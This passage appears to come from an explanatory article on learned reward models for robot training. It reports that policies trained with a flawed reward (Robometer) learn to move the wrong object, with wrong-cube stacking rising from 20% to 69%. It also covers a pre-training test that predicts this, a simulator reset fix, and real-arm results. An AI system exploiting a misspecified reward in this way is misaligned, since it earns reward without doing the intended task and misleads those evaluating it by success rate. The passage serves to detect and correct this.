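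The formula suggests a test that can be run before training. The experimenters run the initial policy, label the outcomes independently, and compare the average reward for outcomes involving the wrong object with the average for the outcomes they could replace. The test predicted correctly in all nine studies, and the experimenters made seven of the predictions in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and training raised the rate of that mistake from 20% to 69%.

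They also found a fix that needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the program moves every object not mentioned in the instruction back to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. Moving the wrong cube then earns no reward. With this change, the policy stopped stacking the wrong cube in that arrangement, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

The difference persisted when they ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Policies trained with the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained with the repaired reward. Their success rates were almost the same, at 17.5% and 18.3% respectively, so comparing only success rates would have missed the difference.

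A system can also keep a true success signal in training. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives failed attempts partial credit based on how closely they resemble successful ones in a separate world model's representation. According to Schaffer and colleagues, the method still uses a true success signal to decide which attempts serve as examples. An error in the representation can then distort the estimate of how close a failure came to success, but it can't turn a failure into an example of success.
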